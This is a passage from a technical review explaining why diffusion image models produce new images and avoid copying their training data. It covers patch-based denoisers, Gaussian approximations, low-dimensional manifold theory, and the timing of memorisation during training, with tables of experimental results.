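The formulas don't specify the patch size. Kamb and Ganguli measured it by running trained networks and checking, at each step, which patch size made the formula's noise estimate most similar to the network's. The best size was large at the start of sampling and fell to 3 by 3 pixels in the last few steps. The formula uses no other information from the trained network.

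They tested two small convolutional networks without attention, a U-Net and an eight-layer ResNet (a stack of convolutions with shortcut connections). They gave the network and the formula the same starting noise and generated 100 images for each combination of network and dataset. They used r², which equals 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the images agreed pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r² for the better of the two local formulas and for the exact optimum.

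| Dataset | Network | Local formula | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| MNIST (digits) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| MNIST (digits) | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| CelebA, 32×32 | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CelebA, 32×32 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |

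The local formula should be compared with the exact optimum because a high r² can be easy to reach. Pictures of clothing on a plain background resemble each other, so even the exact optimum, which copies training images, predicts the U-Net's output with an r² of 0.80. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where copying predicts the output poorly, the local formula's advantage is much larger.

The formula with both constraints and the border adjustment fitted best in almost every case. The exception was the U-Net trained on faces, which the purely local formula fitted better (0.90 against 0.85). The U-Net's window can cover the whole image, so the network can use each pixel's position, whereas the ResNet's window is at most 17 pixels wide. Position is useful for faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout the dataset. The U-Net's faces were also more orderly than the ResNet's.

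The border matters for digits. When Kamb and Ganguli replaced zero padding with wrap-around padding, a ResNet trained on MNIST generated patterns that looked more like a texture and less like separate digits. The matching formula produced similar patterns, although it agreed with the network less closely than before (0.77).

The networks also made mistakes familiar from AI-generated pictures. Those trained on clothing produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with more than one toe, and the formula often produced the same faults from the same starting noise. In roughly the last third of sampling, the fitted patches were less than about five pixels wide. Parts of the image further apart than that influence each other only indirectly, over several steps, so little constrains the total number of legs.

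This is strong evidence that small convolutional networks behave like the patch formula, because it concerns individual images rather than averages. But the patch sizes came from the networks that the formula was supposed to predict, and the images were small. Matching outputs also don't show that the network produces those outputs by comparing its input with stored training patches.

### Errors that different architectures share

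In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view by studying how trained denoisers deviate from the exact optimum. They compared four models trained on CIFAR-10, two U-Nets and two transformers, with the exact optimum on noisy training images at 150 noise levels. The networks nearly matched it at low and high noise but differed substantially between about σ = 0.3 and σ = 10. Around σ = 3, their outputs were more similar to one another than to the exact optimum, so their errors reflect a shared bias rather than accidents of training.

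To test whether the bias was toward locality, Niedoba and colleagues measured how strongly one output pixel responds to each input pixel. At σ = 30, a 13 by 13 patch around the output pixel accounted for half of the total response. At σ = 0.03, a 3 by 3 patch accounted for half. The exact optimum has no such bias toward nearby pixels.

They also explain why training does little to remove this bias toward small patches. At low noise, a small patch of a noisy training image is usually enough to identify the image it came from, so comparing patches gives the same answer as comparing whole images. At high noise, both comparisons give roughly the dataset's mean. A local denoiser therefore has a low training loss at most noise levels.

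During sampling, when the network's inputs are no longer noisy versions of training images, patch averages matched the network better than the exact optimum did at every noise level below about σ = 3. The best patch size shrank as the noise fell, and below σ = 0.3 it was 3 by 3. The network differed from the exact optimum throughout the range of noise levels where Bertrand and colleagues found that a network must do so to generate anything new.

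Niedoba and colleagues then built a denoiser without a neural network. It cuts the noisy image into overlapping patches, replaces each one with a weighted average of the training patches at the same position, and averages the results where patches overlap. The better of two versions uses patches shaped like the region to which a trained network responds most, instead of squares. On CIFAR-10 and on two sets of 64 by 64 images, one of human faces and one of animal faces, this denoiser's output was closer to a trained U-Net's than the exact optimal denoiser's was.

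They compared finished images with SSCD, the copy-detection network that Zhang and colleagues used to measure agreement between models. When the samplers started from the same noise, the patch sampler's images had an average similarity of 0.55 to those of trained networks. The exact optimum scored 0.34, as did a denoiser that treats the data as one Gaussian. The smoothed sampler of Scarvelis and colleagues scored 0.23. A different amount of smoothing might have scored higher, but on this evidence patches describe trained image models much better than uniform smoothing does.

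The patch sampler's images were still visibly worse than the network's. In one example, both generated a brown-haired person against a blue background, but the patch sampler's version had obvious artefacts. Small errors in the middle of sampling grew in later steps. The method also needs a trained network to set its patch sizes and shapes, so it can't predict the right patch size in advance.

### When a patch identifies its source

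Larger patches contain more information about the image, but if they are too large, the model copies training images again. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, July 2026) calculates where this happens. It considers any denoiser that computes each pixel from a restricted observation C of the noisy image, such as a patch, a set of measurements or a randomly altered version of the image. The output at each pixel is again an average over training images, weighted by the probability that each one produced C.

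Let I(C; x) be the mutual information between the observation and the clean image, which measures, in nats, how much C reveals about x on average. The criterion is

I(C; x) > ln n: the denoiser copies,
I(C; x) < ln n: the denoiser does not depend on the particular training set.

If C is the whole noisy image, this reduces to the whole-example threshold of Biroli and colleagues, who had conjectured it for general data.

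Counting matches explains the criterion. Suppose C came from one training image. Another image drawn from the same distribution fits C about as well with probability roughly e^(−I), so about n·e^(−I) other training images are also plausible sources. If this number is much greater than one, the denoiser averages over many images, and replacing the training set with another sample hardly changes the average. If it is much less than one, only the true source fits, and the denoiser returns that image's pixel value.

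Hunt and colleagues prove the result in the limit of large ln n, using a method from the statistical physics of disordered materials. In this limit, the remaining uncertainty about the source is ln n − I when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The corrections are of order (ln ln n)/ln n, which is about 0.2 for 50,000 images, so the boundary is less sharp in practice than in the theorem.

They tested the formula on 5 by 5 pixel patches from CIFAR-10 and CelebA, using training sets of 256 to 16,384 images. For each noise level, they calculated the remaining uncertainty directly from the weights. As the noise fell, the information gained rose along nearly the same curve for all set sizes, then levelled off at ln n for each set. They could not calculate I exactly for real images, so they compared the measured curve with an upper bound that depends only on the pixel covariance. The curve stayed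 close to the bound.

"Generalisation" in this paper means training-set independence. A denoiser that used a single pixel would satisfy the criterion easily and would be almost useless.

### The critical patch size

For independent Gaussian pixels with variance 1, a patch of m pixels in one colour channel carries

I = (m/2) ln(1 + 1/σ²)

nats of information. At σ = 1, each pixel contributes 0.35 nats. A 5 by 5 patch carries 8.66 nats, so a training set needs more than e^8.66, or about 5,800, examples to prevent copying. The same calculation for a whole colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gave about 10^462 examples. Restricting the denoiser to patches turns an impossible requirement into a modest one, although the amount rises quickly with the number of values in the patch. A 7 by 7 patch in one channel needs about 24 million examples, and a 5 by 5 patch in three independent colour channels needs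 about 190 billion.

Setting I equal to ln n gives the critical patch width, above which the denoiser copies:

L_c = √(2 ln n / ln(1 + 1/σ²)).

For 50,000 training images and one colour channel, it has the following values.

| Noise level σ | Critical patch width in pixels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |

The critical width shrinks as the noise falls because each pixel then carries more information, so fewer pixels are enough to identify the source. Hunt and colleagues prove that this holds for any data distribution. This result may explain why the patches of trained networks also shrink during sampling.

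A patch of a real image carries less information than the same number of independent pixels, so the critical width for real images is at least the value given by the Gaussian formula. In a test at σ = 1, patches 5 pixels wide gave equally poor results on a training image and an unseen one. Patches 7 pixels wide gave the best result on the unseen image. With patches 15 pixels wide, the denoiser reproduced the training image perfectly but failed on the unseen one.

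This is why the best patch size is usually close to the critical size. A smaller patch discards information that would improve the estimate, and a larger one returns the nearest training example. Hunt and colleagues describe successful generation as staying near the edge of memorisation throughout sampling.

At the end of sampling, the patches may be above the critical size. With independent Gaussian pixels and σ = 0.1, even a 3 by 3 patch carries about 21 nats, so the denoiser would need about a billion examples to avoid copying from a single one. Above the critical size, the denoiser sets each pixel to the centre pixel of a single training patch, as the mosaic theorem describes. The image can still be new because its parts come from different training patches. The noise is weak at this stage, so the choice of training patch changes only fine detail.

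### Why larger images need little more data

Avoiding copying is useful only if patches below the critical size are large enough to denoise well. The size needed depends on how an image's variation is divided between broad and fine patterns. In photographs, the power at spatial frequency k falls roughly as 1/k^(2−ε), where ε is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If ε were 0, the images would be scale invariant, meaning that enlarging or shrinking them would not change their statistics.

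Noise has the same power at every frequency, so it hides the fine patterns first. The width of the finest patterns still visible grows with the noise as σ^(2/(2−ε)). Hunt and colleagues call this width the spectral scale, and a denoiser has to average over patches at least this wide to recover those patterns. At high noise, the critical width grows as σ√(ln n).

If ε = 0, the spectral scale is also proportional to σ. The two widths then grow together, and a training set that is large enough for small images is also large enough for images of any size. If ε is positive, the spectral scale grows slightly faster, and the training set has to grow to compensate. The largest patch that a denoiser can need is the whole image, which gives

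ln n ∝ W^ε,

where W is the image width in pixels. Without the restriction to patches, ln n would grow with the number of pixels, W².

For example, suppose 10,000 images are enough at a width of 32 pixels, and consider images 1,024 pixels wide. These have 1,024 times as many pixels, so the unrestricted requirement would rise to about 10^4,096 images. With patches and ε = 0.1, ln n rises by a factor of 1.4, and about 450,000 images are enough. With ε = 0.3, it rises by a factor of 2.8, and about 200 billion are needed. Patches therefore greatly reduce the curse of dimensionality in both cases, but whether the number of images needed is practical depends on ε and on constants that differ between datasets.

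Hunt and colleagues measured both widths on CIFAR-10, black-and-white CelebA faces and MNIST, and found that the widths stayed close to each other across noise levels. They saw little sign of the extra growth from ε, though they expect it could become more pronounced for very large images.

The scaling law describes the patch denoiser, and trained networks may need less data. Under the law, each doubling of the image width multiplies the amount of data needed by a larger factor than the previous doubling did. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the opposite for U-Nets trained on faces.

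### Networks that use more than patches

Attention layers violate the assumption of locality, but Kamb and Ganguli also tested their formula on a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10. They reused the patch sizes they had measured on the ResNet. The formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact optimum.

Some of this network's images were incoherent and closely matched the formula's mosaic. Others showed a recognisable object and looked little like the mosaic. In the largest group, which fell between these extremes, the network had apparently turned part of the mosaic into a coherent object and smoothed the background around it. The patch-based formula therefore predicts much of the colour and layout, but it does not explain how attention produces the object.

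Hunt and colleagues found much closer agreement early in training. They trained transformers and U-Nets with attention on subsets of 10,000 images and compared them with the patch denoiser at different stages. This time they chose the patch sizes that gave the lowest denoising error on about 2,000 held-out images. They did not use the trained networks to make this choice, so the agreement cannot come from fitting the patches to the networks. The table gives the median r² after 30 and 400 epochs (passes through the training set).

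| Dataset | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64×64 | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| MNIST | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

The agreement peaked after about 10 to 30 epochs, depending on the dataset and network, and then slowly declined. At their batch sizes, 10 epochs for a U-Net is about 3,100 training steps, and 30 epochs for a transformer is about 4,700. Near the peak, they compared models trained on two subsets with no images in common. Given the same starting noise, the transformers, U-Nets and patch denoisers from both subsets produced similar images.

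The early agreement partly depends on stabilising the network, because its outputs fluctuate early in training, especially in overall colour. Hunt and colleagues suppressed these fluctuations by averaging the network's weights over several epochs and using a more stable form of the training target.

Pixel-by-pixel agreement also understates how much the images change later. It falls only slightly, while patchworks visibly develop into coherent objects whose distant parts fit together. A denoiser limited to small patches can arrange distant parts this way only by chance or through influence spreading slowly from patch to patch.

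The later images still hardly depended on which subset the network had trained on, even after 300 epochs. The longer-trained networks were thus no longer limited to small patches but had not started to copy, so something other than a limit on patch size must have prevented it. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other biases from the architecture or training, such as a preference for linear functions.

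## The view that the data are simpler than their dimension suggests

A trained network can use information from beyond small patches without starting to copy its training images, so something besides locality must prevent copying. One possible explanation is that the data are simpler than their dimension suggests. The curse of dimensionality concerns the hardest smooth distributions in 3,072 dimensions. If photographs vary in far fewer ways than that, or if a few statistics determine most of the denoiser, a modest dataset could be enough.

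### The best denoiser for Gaussian data

The simplest statistics of an image dataset are its mean μ and its covariance matrix, which describes how every pair of pixels varies together. The eigenvectors u_k of this matrix, called principal directions, are patterns whose amounts are uncorrelated across the images. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the amount of pattern k. In photographs, the directions with large variance are broad patterns such as overall brightness, and those with small variance are fine details.

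If the data are Gaussian, these amounts are independent, so the denoiser can treat each direction separately. The best shrinkage factor has the same form as in a fixed basis, c²/(c² + σ²), with the variance λ_k in place of c²:

D(y, σ) = μ + Σ_k [λ_k / (λ_k + σ²)] ⟨y − μ, u_k⟩ u_k.

Take one direction with λ = 100 and another with λ = 0.01.

| Noise level σ | Factor for λ = 100 | Factor for λ = 0.01 |
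|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.015 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The sampling equation also has an exact solution. The amount a of a pattern, measured from the mean, obeys da/dσ = aσ/(λ + σ²), so it stays proportional to √(λ + σ²). A run that starts at σ = 80 with an amount of 80z, where z is a standard Gaussian number, ends at about z√λ, which is 10z for the broad pattern and 0.1z for the fine one. The denoiser's estimate of the final amount reaches 71% of that amount when σ = √λ. This happens at σ = 10 for the broad pattern and σ = 0.1 for the fine one, so layout appears early in sampling and detail late.

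Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, prove that this denoiser has the lowest error of any linear denoiser on every distribution with the same mean and covariance, Gaussian or not. A model restricted to linear functions therefore learns only the mean and covariance of its training set, which contain too little information to reproduce individual images.

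### How close trained networks come to it

At high noise, the exact training optimum is itself almost linear. Its weight on training example x_i depends on ‖y − x_i‖², which equals

‖y − μ‖² − 2⟨y − μ, x_i − μ⟩ + ‖x_i − μ‖².

The first part is the same for every example. If σ is much larger than the spread of the dataset, the other two parts are small compared with σ², and the weight is approximately (1 + ⟨y − μ, x_i − μ⟩/σ²)/n. Averaging the examples with these weights gives a denoiser that multiplies the component along each direction by λ_k/σ², which is what the Gaussian factor becomes when σ² is much larger than λ_k. For CIFAR-10, whose images have a total variance of about 768, the argument applies only when σ is well above 28.

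Wang and Vastola (2024) found that the resemblance continues to much lower noise levels, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*. They tested three published models that Karras and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces. When the input was pure noise of strength σ, the Gaussian formula accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the learned score at every σ above 1.08.

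It is easy to do well on that measure because at σ = 1.08 most of the score is the input noise, which any reasonable denoiser would capture. On CIFAR-10, an unexplained 1% corresponds to a squared error of about 36 in the denoiser's output, or 5% of the total variance of the images. The inputs were also pure noise, not noisy photographs.

Wang and Vastola found stronger evidence by replacing the first steps of the sampler with the Gaussian solution and using the network for the rest. On CIFAR-10, jumping from σ = 80 to σ = 12.9 cut the number of network calls from 35 to 25, and the Fréchet inception distance hardly changed (1.93 against 1.96). Jumping to σ = 5.3 removed four more calls and raised the distance to 2.12. The network's departures from linearity at the start of sampling therefore add little to image quality on CIFAR-10.

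Using the Gaussian formula for the whole run produced images with much the same colours, background, layout and shading as the network's images from the same starting noise, but without their edges and textures. These images were closer in pixel distance to the network's images than those from the exact optimum were. Niedoba and colleagues measured similarity with a copy-detection network instead, and found that the two samplers' images were equally similar to those from trained networks. The Gaussian formula therefore predicts the broad arrangement of an image much better than its recognisable content.

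### Linearity and the change from copying to novelty

Li and colleagues measured how linear trained denoisers are. They mixed two noisy images x₁ and x₂ into (x₁ + x₂)/√2, ran the denoiser on the mixture, and compared the result with the same mixture of its outputs for x₁ and x₂. For a linear denoiser with no constant part, the two would be identical. As the training set grew and the models moved from copying training images to generating new ones, their denoisers became more linear.

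The researchers then fitted a linear function to each trained denoiser at ten noise levels. For models that generated new images, the fitted functions nearly matched the Gaussian denoiser. Li and colleagues interpret this as a bias of the networks towards Gaussian structure, but any good denoiser would give the same result. The linear function closest to the conditional mean E[x | y] is also the best linear predictor of x, which is the Gaussian denoiser for any distribution. Measuring how much of the network's output the linear function misses is more informative.

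At noise levels above σ = 20 and below σ = 0.1, the Gaussian denoiser's output differed from the network's by less than 0.05 per pixel (root mean square). Between these levels, where most of the recognisable content of an image forms, the network was clearly nonlinear, so the Gaussian denoiser produced worse images than the network, especially on a varied dataset such as CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian structure only partly explains generalisation.

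With a fixed network, the gap between the trained denoiser and the Gaussian denoiser narrowed as the training set grew from 68 to 70,000 faces. On 1,094 faces, the gap was smaller for small networks than for large ones. A large network trained on these faces approached the Gaussian denoiser for about 840 epochs, then moved away from it as it began to copy its training images.

Gaussian denoisers computed from 1,094 faces generated nearly the same images as those computed from 35,000. Li and colleagues conclude that a small dataset may contain much of the information needed to generalise, contrary to the view that strong generalisation takes around 100,000 images. This holds for broad patterns, but their networks trained on 1,094 faces produced poorer images than those trained on 35,000, even when a small network or early stopping prevented copying.

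### Why models trained on different images agree

If two halves of a dataset have nearly the same mean and covariance, their Gaussian denoisers are nearly the same too. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, propose this as the main reason networks trained on separate images agree. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks generated similar faces from the same starting noise, and these faces also resembled those predicted by the Gaussian denoisers.

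To test the explanation, they split datasets so that the halves differed in mean or variance along one principal direction. Networks trained on these halves agreed much less. The theory predicts this, but so would most others, because the halves are samples from two different distributions, and good models of different distributions should disagree.

The theory makes more specific predictions about the effect of a limited sample. Suppose we compute the Gaussian denoiser from the covariance of n examples instead of the true covariance. Averaged over possible training sets, the result is approximately the true Gaussian denoiser with the noise variance σ² replaced by a larger number κ:

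κ = σ² / (1 − m/n), where m = Σ_k λ_k / (λ_k + κ).

Here m is roughly the number of directions the denoiser keeps. A finite sample therefore acts like extra noise, and the effect is strong when m is close to the number of examples.

Suppose 50 directions have variance 10 and the other 3,022 have variance 0.05. At σ = 0.1, the noise variance is 0.01. With 1,000 examples, m is 919 and κ is 0.124, about twelve times the true noise variance. With 30,000 examples, κ is only 0.011.

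| Variance of the direction | Ideal factor | Average factor, n = 1,000 | Average factor, n = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

A thousand examples are enough to learn the broad directions, but the denoiser removes most of the fine detail, so its output is too close to the mean. This explains how Li and colleagues could succeed with 1,094 faces even though learning detail requires larger datasets, since their result concerned broad structure.

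The same theory predicts where two denoisers trained on different samples will disagree. Along a direction with variance λ, the variance of the denoiser's output across training sets is proportional to

κ²/(n − m₂) · λ/(λ + κ)², where m₂ = Σ_k λ_k²/(λ_k + κ)².

The disagreement is largest when λ = κ. A denoiser keeps directions with variance much larger than κ and discards those with variance much smaller, whichever sample it learned from, but how it treats borderline directions depends on the sample. Two denoisers therefore differ in broad features at high noise and in fine features at low noise. The disagreement is also greater for noisy images far from the mean along the directions of large variance. It shrinks as 1/n once n is large.

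Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on U-Nets and transformers trained on 300 to 30,000 images. With up to 1,000 images, the networks mostly copied their training data, a behavior that a linear theory cannot describe. With 3,000, they generated new faces, but these looked like an average face, with smooth textures and too little variation in the finer directions. This deficit disappeared at about 30,000 images, as one would expect from the theory.

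The predictions of how much networks disagree were less accurate. With 30,000 faces of 64 by 64 pixels, the predicted and actual differences between two U-Nets had a rank correlation of 0.33 over 1,000 starting noises. This is far above chance, even though the formula uses only the covariance and n, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The actual differences were also much larger than predicted. The shared covariance therefore explains why the networks agree on broad structure, but most of their remaining disagreement comes from the nonlinear part of what they learn.

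### Data on a low-dimensional surface

A single Gaussian cannot describe the shapes that distinguish one photograph from another. The manifold hypothesis is a different claim, that high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. The images of a single disk in the experiments of Kadkhodaie and colleagues are an exact example, because five numbers determine all 6,400 pixels.

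Wang and Vastola found signs of such structure in trained networks. At low noise, a mixture of many Gaussians described the learned score better than a single Gaussian, but only up to about 100 components for CIFAR-10. With more components, the mixture moved away from the network and toward the exact optimum. At σ = 0.1, a mixture of 200 components with 384 directions each did as well as one of ten components with 1,024 directions each. The learned distribution therefore seems to have fewer dimensions near any one image than overall. The number of directions needed increased as the noise fell, and other researchers' measurements also cast doubt on a single fixed dimension for photographs.

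The simplest case for theory is a flat surface. Suppose the data lie on a d*-dimensional subspace, and let P be the matrix that projects onto it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Score Approximation, Estimation and Distribution Recovery of Diffusion Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, show that the score splits into two parts:

∇ log p_σ(y) = (score of the noisy data within the subspace, at Py) − (y − Py)/σ².

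The first part is a function of d* numbers, however many pixels the image has. The second part is the pull toward the data that smoothing the score leaves unchanged. To compute it, a network only has to find the subspace, which it may be able to do well before it has learned the density there.

Their network projects the input down to d* numbers, processes them, projects the result back up and adds a multiple of the original input, loosely like a U-Net. With n examples, its score error shrinks as n^(−1/(d*+5)), up to logarithmic factors. The learned distribution within the subspace converges more slowly, as n^(−1/(2(d*+5))) in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Neither exponent depends on the number of pixels, but the second rate is still slow. If d* = 20, halving the total variation distance takes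 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many examples.

### How fast the error can shrink

Smoother distributions allow faster rates. In *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki, 2023), the true density lies on a d-dimensional cube and has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The total variation error of a diffusion model is then at most about

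n^(−s/(2s+d)),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate for every density in the class, which is what "minimax optimal" means.

The exponent comes from a trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. If the score is built from N smooth blocks in d dimensions, each block has a width of about N^(−1/d), and the squared approximation error is about N^(−2s/d). Estimating N blocks from n examples adds a squared error of about N/n. The two errors are equal when N = n^(d/(2s+d)), and each is then n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the square of the rate above.

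Near-optimality does not by itself explain why diffusion models work on images. With d = 3,072 and s = 2, halving the error still takes 10^463 times as many examples, for the best method as well as for diffusion. The situation changes if the data lie on a flat d*-dimensional subspace. Oko and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks nearly as fast as

n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d*)).

They measure this error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that samples of one distribution must move to produce the other. This measure suits data on a surface because samples slightly off the surface increase the error only slightly. For s = 2, the formula gives the following, ignoring constants and logarithms.

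| Dimension of the data d* | Value of the formula at n = 100,000 | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 8 times |
| 20 | 0.24 | 256 times |
| 50 | 0.53 | 260,000 times |
| 3,072 | 0.99 | 10^309 times |

If photographs had about five dimensions, 100,000 examples would be plenty, but if they had 50, even the low-dimensional rate would predict that error falls slowly as examples are added. The hypothesis therefore explains learning from small datasets only if the surface has a small dimension d*.

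### Curved surfaces and the number of pixels

Realistic data would lie on a curved surface. In an early bound for that case, the exponent of n depended only on d*, but the bound also included a factor of d^(s+d*/2). With d = 3,072, s = 2 and d* = 20, that factor is about 10^42, and offsetting it would take about 10^335 examples.

Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, obtain the same rate, n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d*)) for d* of at least 3, with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of pixels. Their result requires the surface to be sufficiently smooth, with bounded curvature, and the density on it to be bounded away from zero.

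Their main step explains why noise in thousands of irrelevant directions does little harm. Let y = x + σz, and let x′ be another point on the surface that might have produced y. Then

‖y − x′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² + 2σ⟨z, x − x′⟩ + σ²‖z‖².

The last term is by far the largest in high dimension, but it is the same for every x′, so it cancels from the relative probabilities of the candidates. The middle term involves the noise only along directions that connect points of the surface. Azangulov and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this term is bounded for all points on the surface at once, and that the bound depends on d* and not on the number of pixels. Given y, the plausible clean examples therefore lie in a small region of the surface around x, with radius about σ√d* up to logarithmic factors.

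*Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) considers data spread across several subspaces, as when different classes of image vary in different ways, and obtains a score error that depends only on the dimensions of the subspaces. *Linear Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that with K sampling steps the Kullback–Leibler error from taking finite steps is of order d*/K, so simple data also need fewer steps.

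A small Wasserstein error does not guarantee that a model generates new samples, because a model that copied its training set would also approach the true distribution. Its error would shrink at a rate of about n^(−1/d*) on a surface of three or more dimensions. For d* = 20, halving the error by copying takes about a million times as much data, compared with 256 times for the smoother estimate, so learning the density is a substantial improvement. The improvement disappears on surfaces of one or two dimensions. There, Azangulov and colleagues use the exact training optimum, stopped at a small noise level, and it already achieves the rate in their theorem.

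### What the theorems assume about the network

None of these theorems describes the networks used in practice. Oko and colleagues analyse the network that minimises the training loss within a class of ReLU networks with a limited number of nonzero parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, that number is n^(d/(2s+d)), which is smaller than n. Such a network has too few parameters to store the training set, so minimising the loss cannot make it copy the data. Networks used in practice have no such limit, and EDM did copy small training sets.

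Oko and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour sparse solutions even without an explicit sparsity limit, but they do not prove it. To reach the faster Wasserstein rate, they also train separate networks for different ranges of noise. The rates hide large factors, such as the (ln n)^18 in the bound on the squared score error, which is about 10^19 at n = 100,000. The theorems therefore describe how the error scales, but do not usefully bound its size for any real dataset.

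Later proofs use estimators designed even more explicitly around the low-dimensional structure. Azangulov and colleagues choose training examples as anchor points, use the differences between nearby anchors to define small subspaces, and train a small network in each. If a single network must learn these subspaces, their bound on the squared score error grows by a factor of d. The 2026 result for several subspaces uses an algorithm that sorts the examples by subspace, recovers each subspace exactly, and then applies a kernel-based formula for the score.

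Real networks adapt only imperfectly to low-dimensional data. For example, a U-Net kept unnecessary patterns on the disk images. Simple data also do not prevent copying, because the exact optimum of the training loss reproduces the training data regardless of the surface's dimension. The theory shows that a modest sample contains enough information to estimate the distribution, provided the data are simple and the learner favours the right functions.

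*From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (Huang, Jiang and Wu, 2026) includes training in its error bound. It splits the total variation error into four parts, which come from starting the sampler at pure noise, taking finite steps, learning from a finite sample, and not fully minimising the training loss. The third part has to hold for every network in the class, so it cannot be small if the class contains networks that copy the training data well. The fourth treats incomplete optimisation only as a source of error. But a network large enough to copy its training set does so when it reaches the minimum, so stopping short of it can improve the result.

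## The view that training stops before copying begins

Training usually ends before a network large enough to copy its training set reaches the minimum of the loss. On this view, the network first learns a smooth part of the score, which would be much the same for any large sample from the distribution. It learns the part that depends on individual training examples much later, and models generate new images because training stops after they learn the first part but before they learn the second.

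### Two training times

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels (d = 1,024). Their main network had 4 million parameters. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images, measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to unseen faces, and counted copies using the one-third rule.

The FID reached its lowest level at the generalisation time, about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies first appeared at the memorisation time, after about 300 steps per training image. The gap between the two times therefore widens as the training set grows.

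| Training images | Good samples from | Copies from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | about 307,000 steps | 3 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | about 9.8 million steps | 98 |

With 128 images, the same rule predicts the first copies at about 38,000 steps, before the samples are good, so there is no useful time to stop. With roughly 330 images, copying starts just as the samples become good. The run with 1,024 faces is consistent with this pattern. None of its samples were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million.

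The researchers also tracked the training and test errors at one low noise level. The two were nearly identical at first, then separated at a time that was again proportional to n and always before the first copies appeared. So late in the window, a model already behaves differently on its training images than on other images, as Kaiser and Kollmann found for models that produced no copies.

Bonnaire and colleagues varied the network's width fourfold, from 1 million to 16 million parameters. The training time needed to generate good samples and the time at which copying begins both fell in inverse proportion to width, so the smallest training set that leaves a usable window between them hardly changed.

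The researchers repeated the experiment on a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions, where they knew the true distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution fell almost to zero after a training time that did not depend on n, and rose again after a time proportional to n. The pattern was the same with Adam, the optimiser most diffusion models use, but the fall and the rise both came after far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per image is therefore specific to the experiment on faces, while the proportionality to n seems more general.

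### Why repetition does not explain the delay

The delay may occur simply because a network starts to copy an image after enough repetitions. Each training step used a batch of up to 512 images, so each image came up less often when the training set was larger. For the larger sets, copying began at 300 steps per image, when training had used every image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the set.

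Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition alone causes copying by training models on sets of 128 to 512 images and using the whole set at every step. After a given number of steps, every image had been used the same number of times, whatever the size of the set. If repetition alone caused copying, it would have started at the same step for all sizes, but the memorisation time still grew in proportion to n, the number of training images.

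The loss suggests why, because each step follows the gradient of the average error over all n images. Every image contributes to the gradient toward the features that the images share, so that gradient does not weaken as the set grows. But the gradient toward reproducing a particular image comes only from that image, which supplies just 1/n of the average. Smaller batches do not change this, because each image then appears in fewer steps but counts for more in each.

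By the same reasoning, a network should copy a duplicated image much earlier in training than the other images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al.) found that most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had many duplicates in the training set, which fits this prediction.

### Copying, early stopping and too few parameters

Bonnaire and colleagues combine these results into a map with three regions, defined by the number of training images and the number of parameters. If the training set is very small, the network copies it before its samples become good. If the set is larger but the network can still represent the exact training optimum, whether it copies depends on when training stops. Once the set exceeds a threshold size, which grows with the number of parameters, the network cannot represent the exact optimum, and it generates new images however long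 training lasts.

They located the edge of the copying region by finding the smallest training set that gave no copies after a fixed amount of training. When they trained three and eight times as long, the edge moved to larger sets. They expect the edge to approach the third region's threshold as training continues, but they did not train long enough for it to get there.

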